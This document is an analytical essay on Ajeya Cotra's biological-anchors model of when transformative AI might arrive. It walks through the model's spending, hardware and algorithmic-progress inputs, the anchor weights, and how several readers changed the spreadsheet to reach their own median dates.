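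Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", and the template uses 2, but Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5. With no ceiling, spending in 2040 would be $180 billion if it doubled every 2 years and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5.

The ceiling brings the higher figure back towards her original one. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so at 3% growth a ceiling of 1% of GDP would be about $380 billion in 2040. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, the $180 billion becomes about $120 billion. The unrestricted trend would cross the ceiling in about 2042. From then on, spending can grow little faster than the economy, which takes more than 20 years to double.

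Cotra based her cap on the final training run, 1% of GDP, on American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. She expected transformative AI to be worth more than either, economically and strategically, so she allowed the whole project 1% of GDP a year for five years. That total, 5% of one year's GDP, is almost three times the Manhattan Project's share and 1.4 times Apollo's. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the final run can cost 1% of one year's GDP.

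In a reply to a reader, she said she had considered tying the ceiling to world output. Whenever she tried it, she wanted to lower the percentage, because the world would probably coordinate less well than something the size of a nation. She used GDP because it offered more points of comparison. She also saw a lot of room for a more detailed forecast that would start from the economic surplus a transformative model would create.

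### Algorithmic progress

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components of her model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown trained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also showed that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. Cotra largely set aside an older survey of six fields, by Grace, because most of it predated deep learning, though Paul Christiano told her that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

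She then lengthened these times. Image recognition has a clear benchmark, and large groups of researchers can work directly on reaching it with less computation. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one, so any savings have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also combine several skills, such as vision, language and movement, and halving the computation needed to train it might require progress on each of them. These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't establish how much slower. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to prefer a shorter time than the evidence suggested, not a longer one.

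| Anchor | Halving time | Most that algorithms can save | Median requirement, 2020 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Short-horizon | 3 years | 2 | 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3 × 10^33 to 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium-horizon | 2 years | 3 | 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 |
| Long-horizon | 2 years | 4 | 10^38 to 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 10^41 to 10^36 |

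(The short-horizon figures fall by only one and a half orders of magnitude. They would fall by two if the 2020 median were 3 × 10^31, which is the centre of that anchor's distribution in the notebook before rounding.)

The values differ because Cotra thought an anchor with a low compute requirement should also imply that further reductions would be hard to find. If one lifetime's worth of learning, with a modest penalty, is enough, the algorithms of 2020 are already fairly good, whereas if training has to repeat evolution, they are very inefficient and researchers can still improve them a great deal. As a result, the anchors move closer together over time, with the lifetime and evolution medians 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and 10 apart in 2100.

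Cotra also considered breakthroughs that would make an impossible training run feasible. The template can account for them because the user enters one value for 2025 and another for 2100 for the probability that no anchor's computation is enough. In the copy that the tournament's organisers filled in, this probability falls from 10% to 3%. They had collected no forecasts on it, so they probably took both figures from Cotra's settings. If so, the 90% limit on the sheet's output applies only in 2025 and rises to 97% by 2100.

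In the blank template, the row for the most that algorithms can save is zero for every anchor, so the halving times above it have no effect until the user fills in that row.

### The formula, and the year 2040

For each anchor, the sheet finds the chance that the training requirement, after algorithmic progress, is no more than the computation someone could buy that year. It multiplies this chance by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

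P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[ Rᵢ / Aᵢ(t) ≤ D(t) × S(t) ]

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Rᵢ is its requirement with 2020 algorithms, and Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which algorithms have reduced that requirement by year t. D(t) is FLOP per dollar and S(t) is willingness to spend. Multiplying both sides by Aᵢ(t) gives a more convenient version, in which Aᵢ(t) × D(t) × S(t) is the computation needed to match the year's best-funded run using 2020 algorithms.

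A reader can work out 2040 by hand by ignoring the ceilings. FLOP per dollar doubles eight times from 2020, reaching 2.6 × 10^19. Spending doubles seven and a half times from 2025, reaching about $180 billion, which buys about 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years for all anchors, algorithms improve by a factor of 256 over the 20 years, so the run is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 100 times the short-horizon median and 1/25 of the medium-horizon median.

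With Cotra's own halving times and all the ceilings, the run costs about $120 billion and performs 3.1 × 10^30 FLOP. Its effective compute depends on the anchor. These figures are based on logistic curves, with algorithmic progress measured from 2020.

| Anchor | Gain from algorithms by 2040 | Worth of the run in 2020 FLOP | Compared with the anchor's 2020 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 34 times | 1 × 10^32 | 10,000 times as much |
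| Short-horizon | 50 | 1.6 × 10^32 | 16 times as much |
| Genome | 92 | 2.9 × 10^32 | One tenth |
| Medium-horizon | 510 | 1.6 × 10^33 | One nineteenth |
| Long-horizon | 930 | 2.9 × 10^33 | One part in 34,000 |
| Evolution | 1,010 | 3.2 × 10^33 | One part in 32 million |

If each anchor were a single number, the probability in 2040 would be 25%, the combined weight of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. It would jump to 65% in the mid-2040s, when the genome and medium-horizon medians become affordable. The real curve has no jumps because each anchor is spread over many orders of magnitude. The 2040 probability therefore includes part of the medium-horizon anchor's weight and omits part of the short-horizon anchor's.

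One setting could lower these gains. The template has a row for how far each requirement has moved by 2025, and the tournament's copy sets that row to zero for every anchor. Algorithmic progress would then start in 2025 instead of 2020, and losing those five years of progress would reduce the gains by a factor of three to six before any ceiling applies.

The forecast probability rises more slowly in later decades because the trends behind it reach ceilings. At first, all three trends grow at nearly full speed, and the computation available to the medium-horizon anchor, measured with 2020 algorithms, grows tenfold about every two and a half years. Soon after 2040, spending and that anchor's algorithmic progress level off, so growth depends mostly on cheaper chips and each factor of ten takes about seven and a half years. Once FLOP per dollar levels off too, only economic growth remains, and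 the next factor of ten takes almost 80 years. Hadshar gives the best-guess output as about 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100, a rise of 38 percentage points in the 20 years before 2050 and 32 in the 50 years after.

### From an affordable run to TAI

The sheet's probabilities cover only one route to TAI, training one very large model. Other routes could only bring the date forward, so if the inputs are right, the probabilities should be too low. Epoch AI therefore calls the date for this route a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI. Cotra accepted this reasoning, but she thought several distortions pushed her probabilities up, and that after allowing for these distortions, it was unclear whether the probabilities were too low.

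Most of those distortions are obstacles that could delay TAI past 2052, and people tend to notice them only when they try to carry out a particular plan. For example, the scaling laws may break down before models reach the necessary size. Cotra didn't expect data or feedback to be the bottleneck, but she was far from certain.

The ceilings are another reason to expect an earlier date, besides the cheaper routes through specialised systems or an uneven model. They are artificial, because real trends are more likely to slow down than to stop.

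The balance between the two sets of reasons changes over time. Cotra thought the early probabilities were somewhat too high. The late ones are probably too low, because by late in the century the field will have had decades to find methods that don't depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020. She guessed, without a calculation, that the effects roughly cancel out near the median. Someone who weighs the same reasons differently can reach a different date without changing the spreadsheet. One reader who otherwise liked the model thought developers would also have to make a system safe enough to deploy and overcome a public backlash, which alone would have moved his median to 2055 or 2060.

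The spreadsheet can still account for some obstacles. Another reader pointed out that a user who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the 2020 requirement and replace algorithmic progress with a trend in data collection. The user then needs numbers for that trend, which are harder to find than numbers for computation.

### Three fixed trends

R is the only uncertain quantity in the formula. FLOP per dollar, spending and algorithmic progress each have a single value for each year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes this its main objection. The final distribution leaves out uncertainty about these trends, so the curve with its median in 2052 looks more certain than it should, and the critique argues that a proper version would be much wider. Cotra had agreed about one of the trends in a reply under her own post, writing that "the proper modeling technique would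 involve introducing uncertainty on algorithmic progress". She expected that uncertainty to be pretty wide, and ranked the problem alongside horizon length and model size as one of the most important for future research.

The curve would widen more if the errors in the trends were correlated. With Cotra's weights, the six anchors' medians alone have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Suppose that by some year each of the three trends has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. This is reasonable, since FLOP per dollar in 2050 would be seven times lower if it doubled every 3.5 years from 2025 instead of every 2.5. If the three errors are independent, the total standard deviation rises by about a tenth, to about 3.9. If they are perfectly correlated, it rises by about a third, to 4.6. The objection is correct, but the requirement is already so uncertain that only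 correlated errors would widen the curve much. A commenter on the critique observed that a wider curve would raise the probability of TAI by 2030 as well as the probability of a very late date.

The conservative and aggressive sheets partly address this, because they change the trends along with other inputs. They show the results under other assumptions but include no estimate of how likely those assumptions are. Other people later rebuilt the model with ranges of values for the trends.

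Errors in the trends are likely to be linked, although the sheet treats the trends as independent. Cotra's case for high spending in 2040 assumes that AI keeps improving, which would make the companies richer and lenders more willing to lend. Slow algorithmic progress would therefore probably mean less spending too. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* suggests that algorithmic progress may also depend on cheaper hardware. Hadshar reports that some forecasters in the tournament suggested advanced AI might lower the price of computation or set off an economic boom that paid for far larger experiments. In the sheet, the largest economy grows by 3% a year until 2100 regardless of progress in AI.

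A commenter who works in the chip industry pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A TSMC factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. At those rates, a single factory would cost as much as the whole world produces by about 2080, almost exactly when the sheet's FLOP per dollar reaches its ceiling. If rising investment has driven the price trend, the trend must slow well before then. Another commenter replied that factories had become more productive as they became more expensive, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller factories if money ran short. The first answered that smaller factories lose far more output than they save in cost. Neither had public data to settle how much more, but the exchange gives a reason to doubt that prices can keep falling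 at a constant rate for 50 years.

The trends in the spreadsheet also continue without interruption. Cotra wrote that she did not try to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Forecasters in the tournament mentioned a war over Taiwan, which could make chips more expensive for years. A reader of the report was more concerned about regulation. He argued that if it delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that left it out would look bad in hindsight for omitting one of the most important factors, though he also saw reasons to think that governments wouldn't regulate AI in a way that mattered. He accepted that a conditional forecast isn't misleading if its author says at the start that it is conditional.

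## Changing the inputs: the timelines readers got

Readers who disagreed with Cotra had to work out which input they disagreed with, and how far to change it, before the files could give a new date. Several did this and posted their medians, ranging from about 2030 to about 2055. Cotra's own alternative settings give a wider range, from 2040 to at least 2080.

### From an opinion to a setting

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was among the first to comment under Cotra's post. He called GPT-3 the most impressive model he knew of, although it had only a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. He didn't think it crazy to expect transformative results from a model with as many parameters as the brain, trained for the equivalent of 30 years. He wanted to assign at least a couple more percentage points to the possibility that a few more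 orders of magnitude would be enough.

In her replies, Cotra explained which settings would reflect opinions like this. Someone who thinks a GPT the size of the brain would be transformative should put a lot of weight on the short-horizon anchor, and perhaps narrow its range of horizons. The median horizon in that range is 32 subjective seconds, so fixing it at one second cuts the requirement by a factor of 32 and brings that anchor's date forward by about four years at the rates in her spreadsheet. An Open Philanthropy intern later added a separate anchor for the brain-sized GPT view. Cotra found the view plausible but gave it a modest probability. She expected a transformative model to need longer horizons than GPT-3's, and she saw no clear evidence to the contrary in the GPT-3 paper or in later work.

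A reader who thinks 30 subjective years of training would be enough for a brain-sized model would put the weight on the lifetime anchor, but that alone doesn't fully express the view. Running a model at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for a billion seconds takes 10^25 FLOP, a thousandth of the lifetime anchor's median, so the reader also has to lower that anchor's multiplier. Even then, the cut-off will remove half the probability at 10^25 FLOP.

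Another reader rejected the genome anchor and instead compared a person's whole life to a single training run of a modern network, in which researchers choose a few settings by hand and nearly all the learning happens within the run. He guessed that they would need 10 to 100 such runs to find good settings, or only 10 to 100 lifetimes of computation. Someone looked at Cotra's charts and replied that, with her other assumptions unchanged, this would mean roughly a 50% probability by 2035. That estimate is cautious, because on Cotra's trends a $1 billion run in 2025 would already perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 lifetimes of brain computation. Full confidence in the analogy would therefore give a date before 2025. A 50% probability by 2035 corresponds to putting about 40% weight on the analogy and the rest on Cotra's own settings.

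Users enter their opinions about progress in the spreadsheet instead, where each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* relied on this when someone worried that the computation needed to simulate environments might not fall as fast as the computation needed for training. A user who shares the worry can slow progress for the evolution anchor and leave the others as they are. The commenter also thought the issue would hardly matter, since nobody would come close to using that anchor's amount of computation except in scenarios with very long timelines.

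### The Elicit layer

Ought's addition to the notebook let readers enter their estimates as forecasts in Elicit. The questions included how many FLOP/s a transformative model will run on, how many data points it will take to train one, and how likely TAI is to come by each route, such as scaling up deep learning or repeating evolution. Readers could see their own distribution next to those of Cotra, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, with the forecasters' notes explaining their answers. The notebook then calculated a personal curve from the reader's entries.

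Comparing two people's inputs shows where they disagree, even when their dates match. Both might have a median of 2045, one because they expect a small model and slow progress in data, and the other because they expect a large model and short horizons. Their notes would show that they disagree about almost everything except the date. A drawback of the layout is that someone who sees Cotra's distribution before drawing their own may stay closer to it than they otherwise would.

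An Ought employee who announced the feature described the result as a reader's personal curve for when TAI arrives. The questions he listed are all about the training requirement and the anchors, not the trends in the spreadsheet.

### The versions with a date

The weights in the table are percentages for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, in that order. A dash means the person gave no figure.

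| Version | Weights | Other changes | Median | Where the median comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, best guess | 5 / 20 / 10 / 30 / 15 / 10 | None | 2052 | Spreadsheet |
| Cotra, aggressive | 50 for lifetime and short together | Faster trends | 2040 | Her sensitivity analysis |
| Cotra, conservative | – | Slower trends | 2080 or 2090 | Her sensitivity analysis |
| Rohin Shah | – / 30 / 0 / 40 / 10 / – | Lower spending, extra time for safety and public opposition | About 2055 | Spreadsheet, then adjusted by judgment |
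| Kokotajlo, cheaper chips only | Cotra's | FLOP per dollar follows Moore's law | About 2045 | Spreadsheet |
| Kokotajlo, 80% at or below 10^35 FLOP | Cotra's curve, rescaled | None | About 2040 | Arithmetic and a reading of the spreadsheet by eye |
| Kokotajlo, his own settings | – | Every parameter reconsidered | About 2030 | Spreadsheet, as he later recalled it |
| Reader with 10 to 100 lifetimes | – | None | About 2035 | Charts, read by eye |
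| Marius Hobbhahn, best guess | 10 / 24 / 1 / 35 / 17 / 3 | Smaller model, faster algorithms, slower chips | About 2036 | Modified notebook and spreadsheet |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 16 / 40 / 1 / 20 / 10 / 3 | Still smaller model and faster algorithms | About 2032 | Modified notebook and spreadsheet |
| Hobbhahn, independent impression | 10 / 30 / 1 / 31 / 13 / 5 | Room for wars, pandemics and other shocks | About 2041 | Model and judgment |

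*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists more of the output from Cotra's three settings. The conservative, best-guess and aggressive probabilities are 2%, 18% and 45% for 2036, and 60%, 80% and 90% for 2100. It calls these figures probabilities of TAI, although the sheets calculate only affordability. It also gives 2090 as the conservative median, while Shah's summary of the report gives 2080 as the latest median Cotra found plausible. Both dates are consistent with a 60% probability by 2100. Perhaps the conservative sheet produces 2090, and 2080 was the latest median Cotra herself would accept.

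The aggressive settings give the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined weight of 50%, twice their weight in Cotra's best guess. The conservative settings change the forecast most at the end of the century. With her best-guess trends, the evolution anchor's median compute requirement becomes affordable in the early 2080s. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* observes that under her conservative assumptions, affordable compute doesn't come very close to that median by 2100.

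Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter and worked through the report's medians by hand, adopted the spreadsheet's output as his own timeline, with a few changes. He said that quantitative models seldom persuaded him that much. He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that researchers could build a model with so few parameters, and he didn't expect the usual scaling laws to apply if they did. He also moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones, partly because he thought even scientific research wouldn't need the longest horizons.

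He also thought Cotra's spending forecast was closer to an upper bound than a prediction. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, a $1 billion run by 2025 means a $10 billion project. That was about 40% of the $26 billion Google spent on research and development each year, or about 10% of that spending over four years. He didn't rule it out, but it seemed remarkably high for only five years away.

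In the notes to an essay on large amounts of computation, Kokotajlo worked out how much the date would change because of a single disagreement with Cotra, over how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms. He measured her printed curve with a ruler and put her probability at about 50%. As a check, he noted that the medium-horizon anchor has its median just below 10^35 and that the anchors on either side of it have equal weight.

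He then supposed that the right answer was 80%. Raising 50% to 80% without changing the shape of the curve below 10^35 multiplies every probability there by 1.6. The year when Cotra's forecast reached 30% would then be at 48%, close to the new median. Looking at her spreadsheet, he put that year a little after 2040, about ten years before her median.

His own answer was 90%. The same method would multiply the probabilities by 1.8 and put the median where Cotra had 28%, which is only about another year earlier. Kokotajlo considered the method conservative because it leaves an abrupt drop in the curve at 10^35, whereas a realistic curve would tail off before that point and have more probability at lower amounts. Even so, this disagreement alone doesn't bring the median anywhere near 2030. Neither does cheaper hardware, since he found that letting Moore's law continue in full moved Cotra's median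 only to about 2045. He also expected the training requirement to fall faster than Cotra did, and a median of 2030 needs several of these changes together.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, posted his version about two years after Cotra's. He listed his disagreements with the report, then changed the files to match. He said he would have argued for longer timelines if his disagreements had supported them. The only one that did was that he expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5.

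Hobbhahn's weights for the main anchors are close to Cotra's. He made larger changes to algorithmic progress and model size. In his version, the computation required halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years for every anchor. Cotra's median model uses ten times as much computation as the brain, while his uses about a third as much as the brain. He argued that people have to learn from little data and can't learn in parallel, so their brains may need to be larger than a machine's model would. He gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 3% because modern training methods are much more efficient than natural selection and can start from human knowledge. He also thought the cut-off for small training runs was too severe, since he could imagine a successor to the models of his day being transformative.

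His modified model gave 2036, but the timeline he believed had a median of 2041 and a wider spread. The model has no input for a war or a financial crisis, so he changed the anchor weights until the curve looked right, and warned readers not to take those weights literally.

### One reweighting, step by step

The effect of weights alone is easiest to see for a single year. On Cotra's trends, a training run reaches about 3 × 10^30 FLOP by 2040. The first column of figures in the table below gives the chance that such a run, after algorithmic progress, meets each anchor's requirement. These probabilities are illustrative and come from a simplified version of the model, in which each requirement is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude. This choice treats Cotra's target of about five orders of magnitude on either side as two standard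 deviations.

With no weight on the genome anchor, Shah's three stated weights leave a total of 20% for the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these". Cotra gave those three a total of 25%, so Shah can't have kept all her figures. The table reduces each of the three by a fifth so that they add up to 20%.

| Anchor | Chance the 2040 run is enough (illustrative) | Cotra's weight | Points added | Shah's weight | Points added |
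|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 95% | 5% | 4.8 | 4% (assumed) | 3.8 |
| Short-horizon | 68% | 20% | 13.6 | 30% | 20.4 |
| Genome | 34% | 10% | 3.4 | 0% | 0 |
| Medium-horizon | 30% | 30% | 9.0 | 40% | 12.0 |
| Long-horizon | 4% | 15% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Evolution | Under 1% | 10% | 0 | 8% (assumed) | 0 |
| None of these | 0% | 10% | 0 | 8% (assumed) | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 31 | 100% | 37 |

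With all trends unchanged, Shah's weights raise the probability for 2040 from 31% to 37%. The extra weight on short horizons adds about seven percentage points and that on medium horizons adds three, but dropping the genome anchor subtracts more than three.

The simplified model is close enough to Cotra's sheet for this purpose. With her weights, it gives 8% for 2030 and about 20% for 2036, compared with 8% and 18% in the sheet. Its later probabilities are higher than the sheet's, with 53% for 2050 compared with 46%, so its medians are a few years too early and only the differences between them are useful.

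Shah's weights make the median about three years earlier in this model. But his posted median was three years later than Cotra's, so his other changes must have more than offset this effect. Lower spending could account for much of that offset. If the most willing spender paid a tenth of Cotra's figure every year, the median would be about six years later. Shah didn't post the figures he used. He also made a separate allowance for safety work and public opposition.

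Dropping the genome anchor is a popular change, but it has very little effect on the date, and so does the dispute over whether a genome resembles a network's parameters. If the anchor's 10% weight goes to the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, the probability for 2040 falls by less than half a percentage point, because the genome anchor's probability for that year, 34%, is close to the average of the rest.

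Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that the estimates barely change if only the medium-horizon anchor remains. In the simplified model, this holds for the median, which moves by about three years, but not for the near future, where the probability for 2030 falls from 8% to 2%. Nearly all of Cotra's probability for that year comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so removing them eliminates most of the early probability that mattered to Open Philanthropy.

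The same method can separate the effects of Hobbhahn's changes. The baseline probability for 2036 is about 20%. His weights alone raise it to 26%, faster algorithmic progress alone raises it to between 26% and 32% (depending on whether Cotra's ceilings still apply), and the smaller model alone raises it to about 42%. Together, the changes give 53% to 58%, a little above the 50% in his own files, so the breakdown should be roughly right.

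Model size has such a large effect because the notebook ties the number of parameters to it. Hobbhahn's reduction of one and a half orders of magnitude therefore means that training under the neural-network anchors takes about 500 times less compute. His date depends more on his view of the brain, which he supported with an argument but no measurements, than on his forecast that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten praises him for that forecast, which was correct.

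### The dispute over choosing the inputs

Kokotajlo was the most enthusiastic defender of the files in the early discussion. He compared using Cotra's framework to forecasting the climate with a real climate model, rather than by extending a line on a graph of past temperatures, listing factors that might push the temperature up or down, or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. Some people averaged her model with other methods, for example by taking the midpoint between its date and one from trends in world output. He thought this was a mistake, and that everyone's timeline should instead be a variation on her model, with extra parts for whatever they thought it left out.

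Years later, in a discussion of whether Open Philanthropy should have sponsored the report, Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the report, took this as evidence against the method. If biological anchors can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, he argued, users should admit that they start from an intuition and then "hunt around for parameters" to fit it.

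Kokotajlo answered that he remembered the reverse. He said it was "playing around with the model that caused my intuitions to shift", though he added that it was hard to be sure of cause and effect. He agreed that people in general tend to fit models to their intuitions. He considered this a proper use for a model. It could help him state, refine and sometimes change his intuitions, which would still have a central role.

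Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's framework rather than the date. Astral Codex Ten mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He said he would probably also reject an argument for short timelines if it rested on her framework, because he couldn't imagine building anything sound on it.

The posted versions give him a good deal of support. Their medians span 25 years even though everyone used the same framework, and Cotra's own settings extend that range by decades at the late end. The input that moved Hobbhahn's date most, model size, was also one of the least certain. His figure is only one and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's, well within the uncertainty she allowed, and nobody could have shown in 2020 that either of them was wrong.

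But "equally well" is too strong. A reader who keeps Cotra's trends and model sizes but puts all the weight on one anchor gets the date when that anchor's median compute requirement becomes affordable.

| All the weight on | Median date |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 2028 |
| Short-horizon | About 2036 |
| Genome | About 2044 |
| Medium-horizon | About 2045 |
| Long-horizon | About 2063 |
| Evolution | Early 2080s |

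No mixture of the three neural-network anchors can give a median before 2036. A reader who changed only the weights would need to put about 70% on the lifetime anchor to get a median of 2030, even with the rest on short horizons, and none of the posted versions puts more than 16% there. The alternative is to claim that models can be much smaller, that algorithms improve much faster or that companies will spend much more. Other people can argue with those claims and can check the ones about algorithms and spending within a few years, whereas they can't check an intuition of 2030 until that year.

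Someone else in the discussion made a related defence with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. Drake's original estimates implied between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations, and astronomers have found no reliable evidence of any, yet the equation may contain no mistake. By the same reasoning, Cotra could have had the right model with badly wrong parameters, and the natural response is to correct them. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't reflect very well on the model, because people can learn almost nothing from a correct equation if they can't narrow down its inputs.

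The settings can't show whether readers' intuitions came first, but some readers described their views before and after, which is better evidence. Shah's account supports Kokotajlo's side most clearly. His median was about 2040 in 2019 and about 2055 after he worked with Cotra's spreadsheet, so he didn't use it to confirm the date he already had. Another commenter reported longer timelines after reading the report, because some arguments for short ones had turned out weaker than expected. Hobbhahn wrote that he hadn't set out to get an earlier date, but that Cotra's assumptions seemed more conservative the more closely he looked at them.

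Other readers' timelines changed little, or changed for reasons unrelated to the files. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes an estimate of very roughly 10 to 100 years, held before 2020 and not substantially changed afterwards. Shah later returned to about 2045, partly because early AI systems might speed up research and because many runs of a weaker model might do the work of a stronger one. Cotra's spreadsheet has no input for either. In an undated update to his post, Hobbhahn wrote that after "more conversations and thinking" his aggressive settings described his view best, so he reached his conclusion first and then picked the settings that matched it. In another update, from December 2023, he thought even those settings were too slow and gave a median of 2030 or earlier.

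About a year after making a forecast in 2020, Kokotajlo wrote that his median had moved slightly earlier, to 2030, and that his distribution otherwise looked much the same. This confirms the date he later remembered. It also means his median was already close to 2030 in 2020, but it doesn't show whether the spreadsheet had led him to that estimate.

His comparison with climate models is too generous in one respect. Climate scientists can start a model in the past and compare its results with what happened, which limits how far anyone can adjust it to suit themselves. A reader of the draft suggested a similar test of Cotra's method, applying it as if in 1998, 2012 or 2015, when particular well-known networks appeared, and seeing how well the results agreed with those from 2020. The test couldn't confirm the date of TAI, which hadn't arrived in any of those years, but it could show whether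 the conversion from brains to models gives a stable answer or one that changes with the year in which someone makes it.

The advice to derive every timeline from Cotra's model also depends on how much the model leaves out. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that TAI could easily take far more or far less time than the model implies, for reasons the model essentially doesn't include. For example, some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error at any scale, or a new idea from neuroscience may make most of the training unnecessary. Kokotajlo would add those possibilities as adjustments, as Shah and Hobbhahn did, but the adjustments would then come from the same kind of judgment that Yudkowsky suspected of determining the rest.

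One commenter, who shared some of Yudkowsky's criticisms, acknowledged that anyone could use the files to build their own model but thought most people would just look at the default median.

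## Copies, corrections and criticisms made from the files

Two people rebuilt part of the model in another tool, an intern at Open Philanthropy revised the files, and several critics objected to particular steps in the calculation. The critics seldom worked out how far their objections would move the forecast, but anyone can estimate this from the published formulas. The estimates here use the same simplified model as the comparison of Shah's weights with Cotra's. Its median is a few years too early, so only the changes it gives in the forecast are useful.

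### Two copies in Guesstimate

A commenter under Cotra's post rebuilt the model of the 2020 training requirement in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet-like web tool whose cells can contain ranges of values instead of single numbers. Guesstimate draws random values from each range and carries them through the arithmetic. The commenter said the copy couldn't do anything the notebook couldn't, but found the graphical layout very helpful for understanding the model, especially with arrows between the cells.

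The arrows help because a notebook presents a branching calculation as one long column of code. In Cotra's formula, the brain estimate determines the model's FLOP per subjective second, which is then used to calculate both the compute needed to run the model and its number of parameters. A reader of the code has to remember this until the two branches meet again in the training compute, whereas a graph can show two lines leaving the same cell. A graph can also show which anchors share an input, such as the brain estimate, which affects every anchor except evolution.

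The Guesstimate copy could not apply the notebook's cut-off, which removes probability from amounts of computation that companies could already afford. Guesstimate works on one random draw at a time, which is enough for the multiplication that makes up most of the training requirement, but the cut-off changes the shape of a finished distribution and then rescales it. Without that step, the lifetime anchor's median is 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^28. With Cotra's weights, the copy also keeps roughly 5% of the combined probability at amounts where the notebook would have removed it.

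Some readers would be content to drop the cut-off. After Google released its PaLM language model in 2022, one commenter wrote that the main change in their view of the report was that they no longer believed in this discount against the lifetime anchor. The discount had seemed justified because nobody had yet built a transformative model with so little compute, and because machine learning needs much more data than people do. PaLM's abilities made the commenter doubt both reasons.

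David Roodman, an economist who advised Open Philanthropy, made the second Guesstimate model, and a comment under Cotra's post links to it. The model may no longer be easy to find. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022) presented his review of the report, and a reader replied that the link to the model didn't work.

### The GPT-N files

The Open Philanthropy intern, who signed as Eleni, announced a revised version of the model in a comment under Cotra's post. Eleni described GPT-3's successes as recent, which suggests the comment dates from 2020 or 2021. The new files, whose names begin with "(GPT-N)", are in the same folder as the old ones. They add an anchor for the view that a scaled-up language model could transform the world by itself. This anchor assumes that the language model has the same effective horizon as GPT-3 and follows the scaling laws of existing Transformers,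 the type of network behind GPT-3.

The new GPT-N anchor lets a user give weight to next-word prediction without also giving weight to much longer tasks. The short-horizon anchor combines them, because it covers horizons from one subjective second to about 17 minutes. If the GPT-N anchor has a horizon of one second, its requirement is about 32 times lower than the short-horizon median. If half of the 20% weight Cotra gives the short-horizon anchor moves to the GPT-N anchor, the probability for 2036 rises by about two percentage points.

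Eleni left Cotra's best-guess sheet unchanged, so the new files did not produce a new official forecast. Anyone using the anchor had to choose a weight for it and take that weight from the others. Cotra adopted an anchor of this kind in 2022. Eleni also fixed "a couple of minor numerical inconsistencies" between the report and the model, but the announcement doesn't list them. If a figure in the text disagrees with the notebook, readers should therefore check both versions of the notebook before assuming that either the text or the calculation is wrong.

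The calculation still ran about two years after the release, when Hobbhahn used a modified notebook and spreadsheet for his own forecast. The Elicit functions are more likely to break because they need both Google and Ought's forecasting service, and Elicit has since become a tool for searching and summarising research papers. Users who can't run the notebook can still calculate dates in the affordability spreadsheet, where they can change the trends and the anchor weights but not the assumptions about the brain, model size or horizon.

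### Chinchilla and the amount of data

*AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) lists the main summaries, responses and rebuttals. Many dispute the whole approach or discuss the conclusion. Others concern a particular step, and changing that step doesn't always have the effect it first appears to have.

One example concerns the power law that sets the amount of training data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two. Cotra's median model has 3 × 10^14 parameters, so at 20 data points per parameter it would need about 6 × 10^15 data points. That is 600 times the 10^13 calculated by hand from median estimates, and about 60 times the amount implied by the centre of Cotra's distributions.

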